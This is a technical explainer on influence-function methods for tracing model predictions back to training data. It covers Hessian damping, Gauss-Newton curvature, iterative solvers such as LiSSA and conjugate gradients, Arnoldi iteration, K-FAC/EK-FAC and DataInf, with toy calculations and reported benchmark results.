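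Koh and Liang ran into this problem with a small image classifier that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. They added 0.01 to the diagonal of the Hessian, a technique called damping, which raises every eigenvalue by 0.01. The predicted effects of removing each of the 100 most influential examples then had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual effects. However, the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from the parameters it had already reached instead of from scratch.

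Damping the Hessian itself works only if the added number is larger than the most negative eigenvalue. In the two-weight example, it would have to be more than 1. Most later work replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, $G$, which has no negative eigenvalues. Splitting the Hessian into two parts shows where it comes from:

$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top A_i J_i}_{G} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k r_{ik}\, \nabla^2 y_{ik}$$

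Here $y_{ik}$ is the model's $k$-th output on example $i$, and $J_i$ holds the first derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. $r_{ik}$ and $A_i$ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix drops the second sum, the only one containing second derivatives of the network itself. The remaining sum has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers and language models) are.

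For the two weights at $a = b = 1$, every entry of $G$ is 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. $G$ is still singular, but any positive damping $\lambda$ now makes it invertible. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the score of the example that had scored $-2$ becomes $2/2.1 \approx 0.95$, so the example counts as helpful again.

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it doesn't solve the storage problem. As with the Hessian, multiplying it by a vector takes little compute. Wang and colleagues do this with one derivative pass forwards through the network and one backwards.

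Dropping the second sum treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, which is harmless only where the outputs are nearly linear or the model already fits the data closely. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$ for moving away from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. With both changes, the score describes a linearized model that is penalized for leaving $\hat\theta$, rather than the network that retraining would produce.

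Damping matters most in flat directions, where the curvature $\sigma$ is small, because it replaces division by $\sigma$ with division by $\sigma + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a direction with curvature 1 loses 1% of its contribution, one with curvature 0.01 loses half, and one with curvature 0.0001 loses 99%. Wang and colleagues separated the directions by curvature and found that the flat ones are essential for accurate influence estimates, so heavy damping makes the system easier to solve but removes useful information. There is no standard value for $\lambda$. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.01 in one set of experiments and 0.5 in another.

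### Mixed derivatives for altered inputs

Instead of removing a training example, we may want to know what would have happened if its input had been slightly different. Koh and Liang treat this as removing the original example $z$ and adding the altered version $z_\delta$, so the query changes by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}\, s^\top \big(g_{z_\delta} - g_z\big)$$

where $s = H^{-1}q$ as before. This needs no new kind of derivative, only a second gradient, and it also works for text, where a word can't change by a small amount.

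For inputs that vary continuously, such as the pixels of an image, the difference between the gradients is approximately $[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L]\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the input $x$. The matrix of mixed derivatives has one row per parameter and one column per input value. For a model with as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, the matrix would have about 19 trillion entries. The inner-product method works here too. We compute the number $s^\top \nabla_\theta L$, hold $s$ constant and differentiate with respect to the input instead of the parameters. One calculation then shows how a change to any pixel would affect the query.

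In the three-number example, the mixed derivative for changing the 6 to $6 + \delta$ is $-1$, so the predicted shift in the mean is $\delta/3$. This prediction is exact because changing a value leaves the total curvature unchanged.

Koh and Liang used mixed derivatives to attack an image classifier that tells dogs from fish. They adjusted training images in the direction that most increased the loss on a chosen test image, retraining the top layer after each adjustment. The changes were too small to see. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Altering ten was enough for all but one of the 591.

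### The third derivative in a second-order estimate

A second-order estimate can predict the effect of removing a large group of examples more accurately than a first-order estimate, but it requires differentiating the condition that the gradient is zero at the minimum twice.

Let $t$ run from 0 (all the data) to 1 (the group $U$ removed). With $R$ for the average training loss and $R_U$ for the group's share of it, the parameters $\theta(t)$ satisfy

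$$\nabla R(\theta) - t\,\nabla R_U(\theta) = 0$$

Differentiating once at $t = 0$ gives $H\theta' = \nabla R_U$, which is the ordinary influence estimate for the group. Differentiating again gives

$$H\theta'' = 2H_U\theta' - T[\theta', \theta']$$

where $H_U$ is the Hessian of $R_U$. The new object $T$ contains the third derivatives of the training loss, and $T[\theta', \theta']$ is the vector left after multiplying it by $\theta'$ twice. The estimated shift is $\theta' + \frac{1}{2}\theta''$. When the 6 is removed from the values 1, 2 and 6, there are no third derivatives and the estimate improves from $-1$ to $-1.33$, against a true shift of $-1.5$.

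$T$ has $p^3$ entries, or $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ for the smallest GPT-2, but as with the Hessian, we never need to store it. The vector $T[\theta', \theta']$ is the gradient of the number $v^\top H(\theta)\, v$ with $v$ fixed at $\theta'$, so we can compute it with one more round of differentiation. The code must then support differentiating three times, and it often doesn't support even two.

A second-order estimate also requires solving a new linear system for every group, even if we solve for the query first, because its extra terms contain $\theta'$, the group's own effect on the parameters.

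### Two partial corrections

In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2020) keep the group's Hessian but drop the third-derivative term, which they assume is small. This term is zero for linear regression with squared error. In a neural network, even squared error has nonzero third derivatives, because the network multiplies weights together. For the two-weight network, one of these derivatives is $2b$.

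The second-order method for groups also keeps the total weight of the data constant by raising the weight of the remaining examples as the group's weight falls. This divides the first-order estimate by the fraction of the data that remains. The second-order correction then depends on how much the group's average Hessian differs from that of the whole training set.

Heo and colleagues leave the parameter shift at first order, so they drop both the group's Hessian and the third derivatives. They instead improve the last step, from the parameters to the query. With $\delta$ now standing for the estimated parameter shift and $H_f$ for the Hessian of the query, they estimate the change in the query as

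$$q^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_f\, \delta$$

The extra term is a sum over pairs of examples in the group. A pair's contribution is positive when the two examples change the query in similar ways, assuming $H_f$ has no negative eigenvalues.

The three-number example shows what each correction repairs. The query is again the loss at a test value of 2.

| Estimate | Shift in $\theta$ without 1 and 2 | Change in test loss without 1 and 2 | Change in test loss without 6 |
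|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Corrected parameter shift (Basu) | +3 | +3 | −1.5 |
| Corrected query (Heo) | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both corrections | +3 | +7.5 | −0.375 |
| Actual retraining | +3 | +7.5 | −0.375 |

Correcting only the parameter shift makes the estimate for the 6 worse, because a straight-line approximation of the test loss is even less accurate over a longer distance. Together, the corrections give the exact answer, but only because every loss here is quadratic.

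Basu and colleagues tested their second-order method by removing between 1.6% and 60% of the training data and retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the estimates' correlation with the true effects rose by more than 55% when they removed half the data. For small random groups, the method offered little improvement. For a neural network with two hidden layers, both the ordinary and the second-order estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the true effects.

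Heo and colleagues compared the methods on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. For each combination, they removed 50 groups of similar examples, most with 400 examples each, and retrained from scratch after each removal. Their estimate had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the correlation for ordinary influence. Adding up individual scores is least accurate for groups of similar examples, so the gain for random groups may well be smaller.

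Heo and colleagues found that adding Basu and colleagues' term to their own either made almost no difference or substantially lowered the correlation, unlike in the toy example. They argue that although a network's loss is smooth in its parameters, the trained parameters may not change smoothly with the data weights, so a second-order expansion in those weights is unreliable.

They also used the pairwise term to choose training data for the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1-8B. They picked 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples, one at a time, penalising candidates that overlapped with earlier picks. The average score over seven tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for a random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest ordinary influence. On grade-school mathematics, however, two methods that only selected text similar to the task did better.

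The calculation took 31 GPU-hours with or without the pairwise term, which added less than a minute per task. But the term requires multiplying the inverse Hessian by the gradient for every candidate, which Heo and colleagues could do only by first compressing the gradients into a much smaller space.

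## Solving for the inverse product by iteration

Finding the inverse Hessian-vector product $s = H^{-1}q$ means solving $Hs = q$ when the only practical operation on $H$ is multiplying it by a vector. An iterative solver starts from a guess for $s$, multiplies it by $H$, compares the result with $q$ and adjusts the guess. It keeps only a few vectors in memory, each with one entry per parameter. In most recent work on neural networks, $H$ is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, because the solvers below need every eigenvalue to be positive.

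### Conjugate gradients

Solving the system is the same as finding the lowest point of the quadratic

$$h(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^\top H s - q^\top s$$

because its gradient is $Hs - q$. The method of conjugate gradients walks down this quadratic and chooses each new direction so that moving along it doesn't undo earlier progress. Each step takes one Hessian-vector product.

In the toy case with curvatures 10 and 0.1 and a query gradient of (1, 1), the solution is (0.1, 10). Starting from zero, the first step reaches (0.198, 0.198) and the second reaches the exact solution. With $p$ parameters, an exact solution can take $p$ steps, although Koh and Liang note that fewer steps give a good approximation in practice.

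Each product with the full Hessian requires a pass over all the training data. For the grammar model with 2.4 million training sentences, 100 steps would take about 240 million single-sentence products to answer one query. Using a random sample of the data at each step would reduce the computation, but as Wang and colleagues point out, conjugate gradients tends to work poorly with sampled gradients. Its search directions remain conjugate only if the matrix stays the same, and each new sample changes the matrix.

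### The Neumann series and LiSSA

For a number $a$ between 0 and 2, $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$ The Neumann series is the same formula for matrices. With a step size $\alpha$,

$$H^{-1}q = \alpha \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha H)^j q$$

We don't have to compute the powers, because each repetition of a simple update adds one more term:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha\,(H s_k - q), \qquad s_0 = 0$$

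This is ordinary gradient descent on the quadratic $h(s)$. If there is damping, $H + \lambda I$ takes the place of $H$.

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha\sigma$. The error shrinks in every direction only if all the curvatures are positive and the step size satisfies $0 < \alpha < 2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. If a curvature is $-1$, as in the earlier two-weight network, the error in that direction grows at any step size. Wang and colleagues use a stricter limit, $1/(\sigma_{\max} + \lambda)$, which also prevents overshooting. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) first divides the Hessian by its largest eigenvalue, so that a step size of 1 works.

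Unlike conjugate gradients, this update still works when the Hessian is sampled. LiSSA, short for "linear time stochastic second-order algorithm", replaces $H$ at each step with the Hessian of the loss on one random training example or a small batch. Koh and Liang adapted it from work on optimisation by Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, who had used it only for generalized linear models. The sampled Hessians equal $H$ on average, but a single run is noisy, so Koh and Liang average the results of several runs.

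Many published versions add $q$ at each step instead of $\alpha q$, so they converge to the solution divided by $\alpha$. This rescales all the scores without changing their order.

### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Koh and Liang tested both solvers on MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, using logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. They chose a test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. With conjugate gradients, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

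LiSSA was also accurate with 10 repeats of 5,000 iterations. Each iteration used a single image, so the calculation took 50,000 single-image products, fewer than one step of conjugate gradients requires. One repeat was enough to identify the most influential images, though the estimates were noisier.

Koh and Liang used conjugate gradients for their small convolutional network, where the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.86. They therefore tested LiSSA against retraining only on a convex model, with a penalty on large parameters that keeps every curvature well above zero. Such a model is much easier to handle than a large network.

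### Why flat directions converge slowly

Suppose $H$ has only two curvatures, 1 and 0.001, and the step size is 0.9. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.1 in the steep direction and by 0.9991 in the flat one. The table shows how much of the correct value the solver has reached after $J$ steps. The last column uses a damping formula derived below.

| Steps | Steep direction | Flat direction | Flat direction, damping formula |
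|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 59% | 47% |
| 3,328 | 100% | 95% | 75% |

The steep direction is within 1% of its correct value after two steps, while the flat one takes 3,328 steps to come within 5%. A larger step size doesn't help much, because it has to stay below 2 or the steep direction diverges, and even close to that limit the flat direction needs about 1,500 steps.

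The condition number, $\kappa$, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 1,000 here. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, compare how quickly the two methods converge. After $K$ steps, the error shrinks in proportion to $(1 - 1/\kappa)^K$ for the Neumann series and $(1 - 1/\sqrt{\kappa})^K$ for conjugate gradients. At $\kappa = 1{,}000$, these factors fall to 5% after about 3,000 steps and 94 steps, respectively. But 94 conjugate gradient steps, each using all 55,000 images, take over 5 million single-image products, so 3,000 Neumann steps on small samples can still take far less computation.

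### Stopping early adds hidden damping

It is tempting to stop before the flat directions have converged. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the first $J$ terms of the series add up to

$$\alpha \sum_{j=0}^{J-1} (1 - \alpha\sigma)^j = \frac{1 - (1 - \alpha\sigma)^J}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha J \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

while the exact inverse is $1/\sigma$. If $\alpha J\sigma$ is large, the exponential vanishes and the result is $1/\sigma$, as it should be. If $\alpha J\sigma$ is small, the numerator is about $\alpha J\sigma$, so the result is about $\alpha J$ no matter how small $\sigma$ is.

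Damping has the same two limits. With an amount $\mu$ added to the curvature, the inverse $1/(\sigma + \mu)$ is close to $1/\sigma$ in steep directions and to $1/\mu$ in flat ones. Setting $1/\mu = \alpha J$ makes the limits match, so

$$\alpha \sum_{j=0}^{J-1} (I - \alpha H)^j \approx \Big(H + \frac{1}{\alpha J} I\Big)^{-1}$$

If the solver already uses damping $\lambda$, the total damping becomes about $\lambda + 1/(\alpha J)$. Wang and colleagues derive this result for attribution, and *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) gives the same approximation for bi-level problems in general. The approximation is rough between the two limits, as the table shows. After 3,328 steps, the formula gives 75% for the flat direction, but the solver has reached 95%.

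The hidden damping can easily be larger than the damping a researcher chose. At a step size of 0.9, stopping after 1,000 steps adds about 0.0011. If the researcher chose $\lambda = 0.0001$, the total damping is about 12 times the intended value.

Wang and colleagues tracked the solver's progress on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The solution converged first in the steep directions, but the linear datamodeling score kept rising as the flatter ones converged. The solver was also difficult to tune, because the score was very sensitive to the step size, and the best step size was 1 on one dataset and 0.01 on another. They mention published comparisons in which influence functions computed with LiSSA did worse than plain dot products of gradients, and argue that a badly solved linear system can make influence functions look less reliable than they are.

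### Choosing the settings from the Hessian

*HyperINF* (2024) cites earlier doubts about whether LiSSA is stable and converges at all. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, show that its three settings can come from two properties of the Gauss-Newton matrix: the largest eigenvalue, $\sigma_{\max}$, and the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Both can be estimated from products with random vectors. Their rules are

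$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max} + \lambda}, \qquad \text{batch size} \geq \frac{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad J \approx \frac{2}{\alpha\lambda}$$

where the 2 in the batch rule is a moderate safety factor.

The batch size matters because a small sample can have much higher curvature than the full training set. Suppose a model has one parameter and ten training examples, nine with zero curvature and one with a curvature of 10. The average curvature is 1, so a step size of 0.5 looks safe. If each step samples one example, the error stays the same nine times out of ten, and otherwise gets multiplied by $1 - 0.5 \times 10 = -4$. The average error halves with each step, but the average *squared* error grows by a factor of at least 2.5, so any single run is useless even though the estimate is correct on average. Sampling four examples at a time, with replacement, stops this growth.

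Klochkov and Liu calculated settings for several public models, using a damping of 5:

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| OPT (text) | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 (text) | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral (text) | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

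For the language models, one ordinary text sequence per step is a large enough batch. Klochkov and Liu's code runs LiSSA on 7-billion-parameter models with four A100 GPUs. It approximates each matrix-vector product by shifting the parameters slightly, which takes three forward passes and one backward pass.

In a test of the effect of batch size, the iteration ran for 1,000 steps on ResNet-18 with batches of 200, 100 and 10 images. The scores for batches of 10 were averaged over ten runs. They settled more slowly than the scores for larger batches, even though the ten runs together used as much data as the run with batches of 100.

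Klochkov and Liu also compared the scores for ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 with the results of fine-tuning each trained model on one example, with penalties for changing its outputs or parameters. This tests the solver more directly than retraining from scratch. They used 25 training images and 500 test images. For some training images the two methods agreed closely, and for others both gave values near zero. For a third group, both gave large values that disagreed. They suggest that in those cases fine-tuning moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

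The step counts are this low only because the damping is high. Reducing it from 5 to 0.05 would raise Mistral's count from about 2,000 to over 200,000. Mistral's average curvature is only 0.00008, and its trace implies that at most about 115,000 of its 7 billion directions have a curvature above 5. The damping outweighs the curvature in all the others, so the calculation mostly scales down a small number of high-curvature directions and treats the rest almost alike.

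That can still be useful. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the steep directions may represent general features of language, such as sentence structure, and the flat ones may represent more specific content. They used OPT's gradients to compare ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, with and without the inverse Hessian. Unrelated sentences generally looked less alike with the inverse Hessian, so the paraphrases stood out more.

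### Arnoldi iteration

Arnoldi iteration finds the steepest directions of the Hessian once and reuses them for every query. Schioppa and colleagues start with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly multiply it by $H$. Each product stretches the vector most along the steep directions. If a steep direction has curvature 1 and a flat one 0.001, a single product makes the flat component 1,000 times smaller relative to the steep one. After each product, the algorithm subtracts the components along the earlier vectors, so that what remains points in a new direction.

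After 200 products, the Hessian restricted to these directions is a matrix of about 200 by 200, small enough to decompose exactly. Its largest eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ and their directions $e_i$ approximate those of the full Hessian. Keeping the top $k$ gives

$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(e_i^\top q)(e_i^\top g_z)}{\sigma_i}$$

Each gradient is now reduced to $k$ numbers, which software can compute without storing the gradient itself.

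Schioppa and colleagues compared this method with LiSSA on a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, after giving 20% of the training images random labels. They ranked the images by self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss, which tends to be high for mislabelled examples. This makes every image its own query, so LiSSA has to solve a new system for each one.

| Method | Scoring time (seconds) | Average precision |
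|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 iterations | 4,900 | 95.0 |
| Arnoldi, 10 directions | 0.2 | 84.0 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 1.9 | 92.9 |
| Random projection, 100 directions | 1.9 | 93.9 |

Average precision is 100 when all the mislabelled images rank above all the others. Arnoldi was thousands of times faster than LiSSA and slightly less accurate, but that excludes the 353 seconds it spent finding the directions. Including that time, it was about 14 times faster in this test. The advantage grows with the number of queries because Arnoldi finds the directions only once.

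Random projection, which ignores curvature, did slightly better than Arnoldi here, so this task is a poor test of the inverse Hessian. Curvature helped more on a translation model, where Schioppa and colleagues looked for sentences paired with the wrong translation. With 10 directions, Arnoldi's average precision was 47.8, compared with 31.3 for random projection.

The method also scaled to a vision model with 300 million parameters. Finding its top 200 eigenvalues took 15 hours. In another experiment, Schioppa and colleagues scored 100 million German-English sentence pairs at 2.2 million per hour. Training on the 10% with the lowest self-influence gave a translation score (BLEU) of 30.8, compared with 17.8 for training on all the pairs.

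Arnoldi's main weakness is that it discards the flat directions entirely. In the toy case with curvatures 10 and 0.1, example A scores 1.2 and example B scores 0.3. Keeping only the steep direction gives 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, which reverses their ranking.

Schioppa and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an error in a flat direction barely changes the value of the quadratic that the solver minimizes, and that noise in the estimated Hessian does the most damage in flat directions. The second argument is a good reason for caution, but the first is weaker for attribution because the quadratic measures the effect on the training loss, and a query may depend strongly on a direction that barely affects that loss. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the flat directions matter.

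Arnoldi keeps only the gradient's components along a few steep directions, while LiSSA with a damping of 5 shrinks the components along steep directions and leaves those along flat directions almost unchanged. Both are considered approximations of the same inverse, but they can rank training examples very differently.

### A new solve for every query

LiSSA and conjugate gradients both solve for one particular $q$. When the query changes, the solver has to start again, and most of the previous work can't be reused. Zhu and Cangelosi say LiSSA usually needs hundreds to thousands of Hessian-vector products. Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, needs fewer iterations because it starts from an approximation of the curvature that is quick to compute, but it still runs them for each query.

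For a single query, the solve may be a small part of the total computation. At Klochkov and Liu's settings, the solve for Mistral takes 2,000 products on one sequence each, far less work than computing gradients for millions of training documents. The solve takes up a larger share when there are thousands of queries, or when the training gradients are already stored and the solve is most of the remaining computation.

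*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) tries to avoid solving for the inverse product by taking gradient steps on selected training examples in advance and recording how the parameters move. Each new query then needs only forward passes, but the preparation has to cover every training example someone may later want to score.

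## Approximating curvature layer by layer

We can fit an approximation of the curvature once and reuse it for every query, instead of solving a new linear system each time. The approximation has to be small enough to store and easy to invert.

Most later work builds on K-FAC, a method that Martens and Grosse (2015) proposed in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) still ranks it among the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning. K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the memory and compute needed to store and invert the approximation don't depend on how much data was used to estimate it.

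### Two small matrices per layer

The Gauss-Newton matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters. K-FAC first sets an entry to zero if its two parameters belong to different layers. Such an entry is large when changing the two parameters moves the model's outputs in similar ways, so this step discards the interaction between layers. The remaining entries form one square block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

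The blocks are still far too large. The wide layers in the smallest GPT-2 have 24 weight matrices, each with 768 × 3,072 = 2,359,296 weights. Leaving out the bias terms, the block for one of these matrices has about 5.6 trillion entries and takes 22 terabytes at 4 bytes per entry.

The second step uses the structure of a layer's gradient. The layer multiplies a vector of inputs $a$, called activations, by its weight matrix to get the outputs. Backpropagation computes $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight that connects input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_i \delta_j$. Each of the 2.4 million derivatives is therefore the product of one of 768 activations and one of 3,072 back-propagated gradients.

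For a model trained with cross-entropy, each entry of the Gauss-Newton matrix is an average of products of two such derivatives. The entry for the weights $i \to j$ and $k \to l$ is the average of $a_i a_k \delta_j \delta_l$ over the data. K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages: the average of $a_i a_k$ times the average of $\delta_j \delta_l$. For the whole block,

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big] = A \otimes S$$

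where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

For the example layer, $A$ is 768 by 768 and $S$ is 3,072 by 3,072. Together they have about 10 million entries and take 40 megabytes, roughly 550,000 times less than the full block. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so we only have to invert the two small matrices. At $10^{15}$ operations per second, inverting the full block would take about 3.6 hours, compared with about 30 microseconds for the two factors.

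To compute the gradients in $S$, the software draws a label for each input from the model's own predictions and backpropagates the loss on that label. Grosse and colleagues point out that using the training labels instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which has less favourable properties.

### When the product of averages is wrong

Replacing the average of products with the product of averages is exact if the activations and the back-propagated gradients are independent. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a proof that the approximation is also exact for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. In ordinary networks, inputs that activate a layer strongly may tend to produce unusually large or small gradients there.

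We can see the effect with a single weight and two data points. In both cases below, the activations are 1 and 3, and so are the back-propagated gradients, but the two are paired differently in each case.

| Pairing | Derivatives | True curvature | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large activation with small gradient | 3 and 3 | 9 | 25 |
| Large activation with large gradient | 1 and 9 | 41 | 25 |

K-FAC gives the same answer both times because it averages the squared activations (5) and the squared gradients (5) separately. The pairing is lost.

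### Correcting the eigenvalues

Multiplying each eigenvalue of $A$ by each eigenvalue of $S$ gives the eigenvalues of $A \otimes S$. In the example layer, K-FAC builds 2.4 million eigenvalues this way from 3,840 numbers. Storing the 2.4 million separately takes just 9 megabytes, so there is no need to build them from products.

*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced the correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC. The correction keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly, by averaging the square of the gradient's component in that direction. This takes another pass over the data. In the single-weight example, the correction gives exactly 9 and 41.

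With more than one weight, the eigenvectors themselves can be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't change them. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. The first data point has inputs (2, 1) and a back-propagated gradient of 3, and the second has inputs (2, −1) and a gradient of 1. The true block and its approximation are

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 8 \\ 8 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{K-FAC}} = G_{\text{EK-FAC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

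The input products $2 \times 1$ and $2 \times (-1)$ cancel in $A$, so K-FAC treats the two weights as unrelated. EK-FAC's correction leaves the curvature values of 20 and 5 unchanged because they are already right. For a query with the gradient (1, 0) and a training example with the gradient (0, 1), the exact influence score is −0.22, but EK-FAC gives 0.

A closer approximation of the curvature may not produce better scores. According to the 2018 paper on the correction, approximating $G$ more closely doesn't guarantee a closer approximation of $G^{-1}$ times a gradient. Errors in the flattest directions add little to the difference between the two matrices, but inversion magnifies them.

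### Applying the inverse

To apply the damped inverse for one layer, we arrange that layer's part of the query gradient as a matrix $V$ with the same shape as the weights, here 3,072 by 768. With $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ for the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, the calculation has three steps:

1. Rotate the gradient into the eigenvector directions by computing $Q_S^\top V Q_A$.
2. Divide each entry by its corrected eigenvalue plus the damping $\lambda$.
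3. Rotate the result $V'$ back by computing $Q_S V' Q_A^\top$.

Each rotation takes about 9 billion multiplications for the example layer, and no matrix is larger than 3,072 by 3,072. A new query repeats only these three steps. Fitting the two factors and finding their eigenvectors take a lot of computation, but they happen only once per model.

The amount of damping doesn't affect how much computation this approximation takes. This is an advantage over LiSSA, which needs more steps as the damping falls. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to 10% of that layer's average eigenvalue. For Mistral, a 10% rule would give a damping of about 0.000008, whereas Klochkov and Liu used 5 for LiSSA.

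For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, EK-FAC stores eigenvectors and eigenvalues that take $M/P + P/M + 1$ times as much memory as the weights. For the example layer, that is 5.25 times as much, or 50 megabytes.

### Scaling to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest model in influence-function research was a 300-million-parameter vision model studied by Schioppa and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

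K-FAC had to be adapted because a transformer layer applies the same weights to every token of a text, so the layer's gradient is a sum over tokens. The curvature for the whole text would be $T$ times that for one token if the $T$ tokens contributed independently, and $T^2$ times if they all contributed the same gradient. Grosse and colleagues expect directions to vary between these extremes, with grammatical roles closer to independent and the topic of a text correlated over long distances. They fitted $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues using the full gradient of each text. In a transformer, the eigenvalue correction therefore also reduces the error from treating tokens separately.

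"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" computes influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and leaves out the attention layers and the embeddings. For the largest models, it also ignores some of the curvature within each layer to save memory.

Retraining such models to check the scores would have taken too much compute, so the team used a fine-tuning target called the proximal Bregman response function. It increases the weight of one training example while penalising changes to the model's outputs and parameters. The tests covered small regression and image models, with 500 training examples each, and the 810-million-parameter language model, with five queries. EK-FAC's scores correlated with the target about as well as LiSSA's, and both did better than plain dot products of gradients.

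EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over ten queries, even counting the time to fit the factors, and the gap grows with the number of queries. The fine-tuning target used to test accuracy is damped and tied to the trained parameters in the same way as the formula. Agreement with it therefore shows that EK-FAC approximates the damped inverse well, but not that the scores predict the results of retraining.

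Ignoring the curvature between layers also makes the influence score a sum with one term per layer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly over the layers on average. The lowest and highest layers responded more to wording, and the middle ones to abstract themes. This is evidence against calculating influence only for the last layer, another common way of saving computation.

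With the inverse product this cheap, the gradients of the training examples became the main cost.

### Averaging inverses instead of inverting an average

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, also treat each layer separately but don't use Kronecker factors. They write a layer's curvature as the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ over the training examples, where $g_i$ is the example's gradient for that layer, computed with its training label. Inverting the damped average is expensive. For a single example, however, the damped matrix has a simple inverse:

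$$\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + g_i^\top g_i}\right)$$

DataInf averages these single-example inverses instead of inverting the average. Computing the scores then requires only dot products between gradients. Computation grows linearly with the number of examples and the number of parameters, and the method never stores a matrix.

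Averaging the inverses of each example's curvature can give a very different result from inverting the average curvature. Suppose a layer has one parameter, the damping is 0.1, and two examples have squared gradients of 0 and 10. The average curvature is 5, so the correct inverse is $1/(5 + 0.1)$, or about 0.2. The single-example inverses are 10 and about 0.1, and their average is about 5, which is about 26 times the correct value.

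DataInf's formula also causes a problem in larger layers. With no curvature, the damped inverse gives every direction a weight of $1/\lambda$. The exact calculation reduces this weight by a fraction $\sigma/(\sigma + \lambda)$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$, so steep directions lose nearly all of it. In DataInf, the fractions removed across all directions in a layer add up to less than 1, because each example reduces the inverse only along its own gradient. DataInf can therefore remove nearly all the weight from one steep direction or a little from many. If a layer has hundreds of steep directions, most keep nearly their full weight, and the result is close to a plain dot product of gradients.

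Kwon and colleagues prove an upper limit on the method's error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They therefore recommend the method for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices alongside them, with a rank that sets how thin the matrices are.

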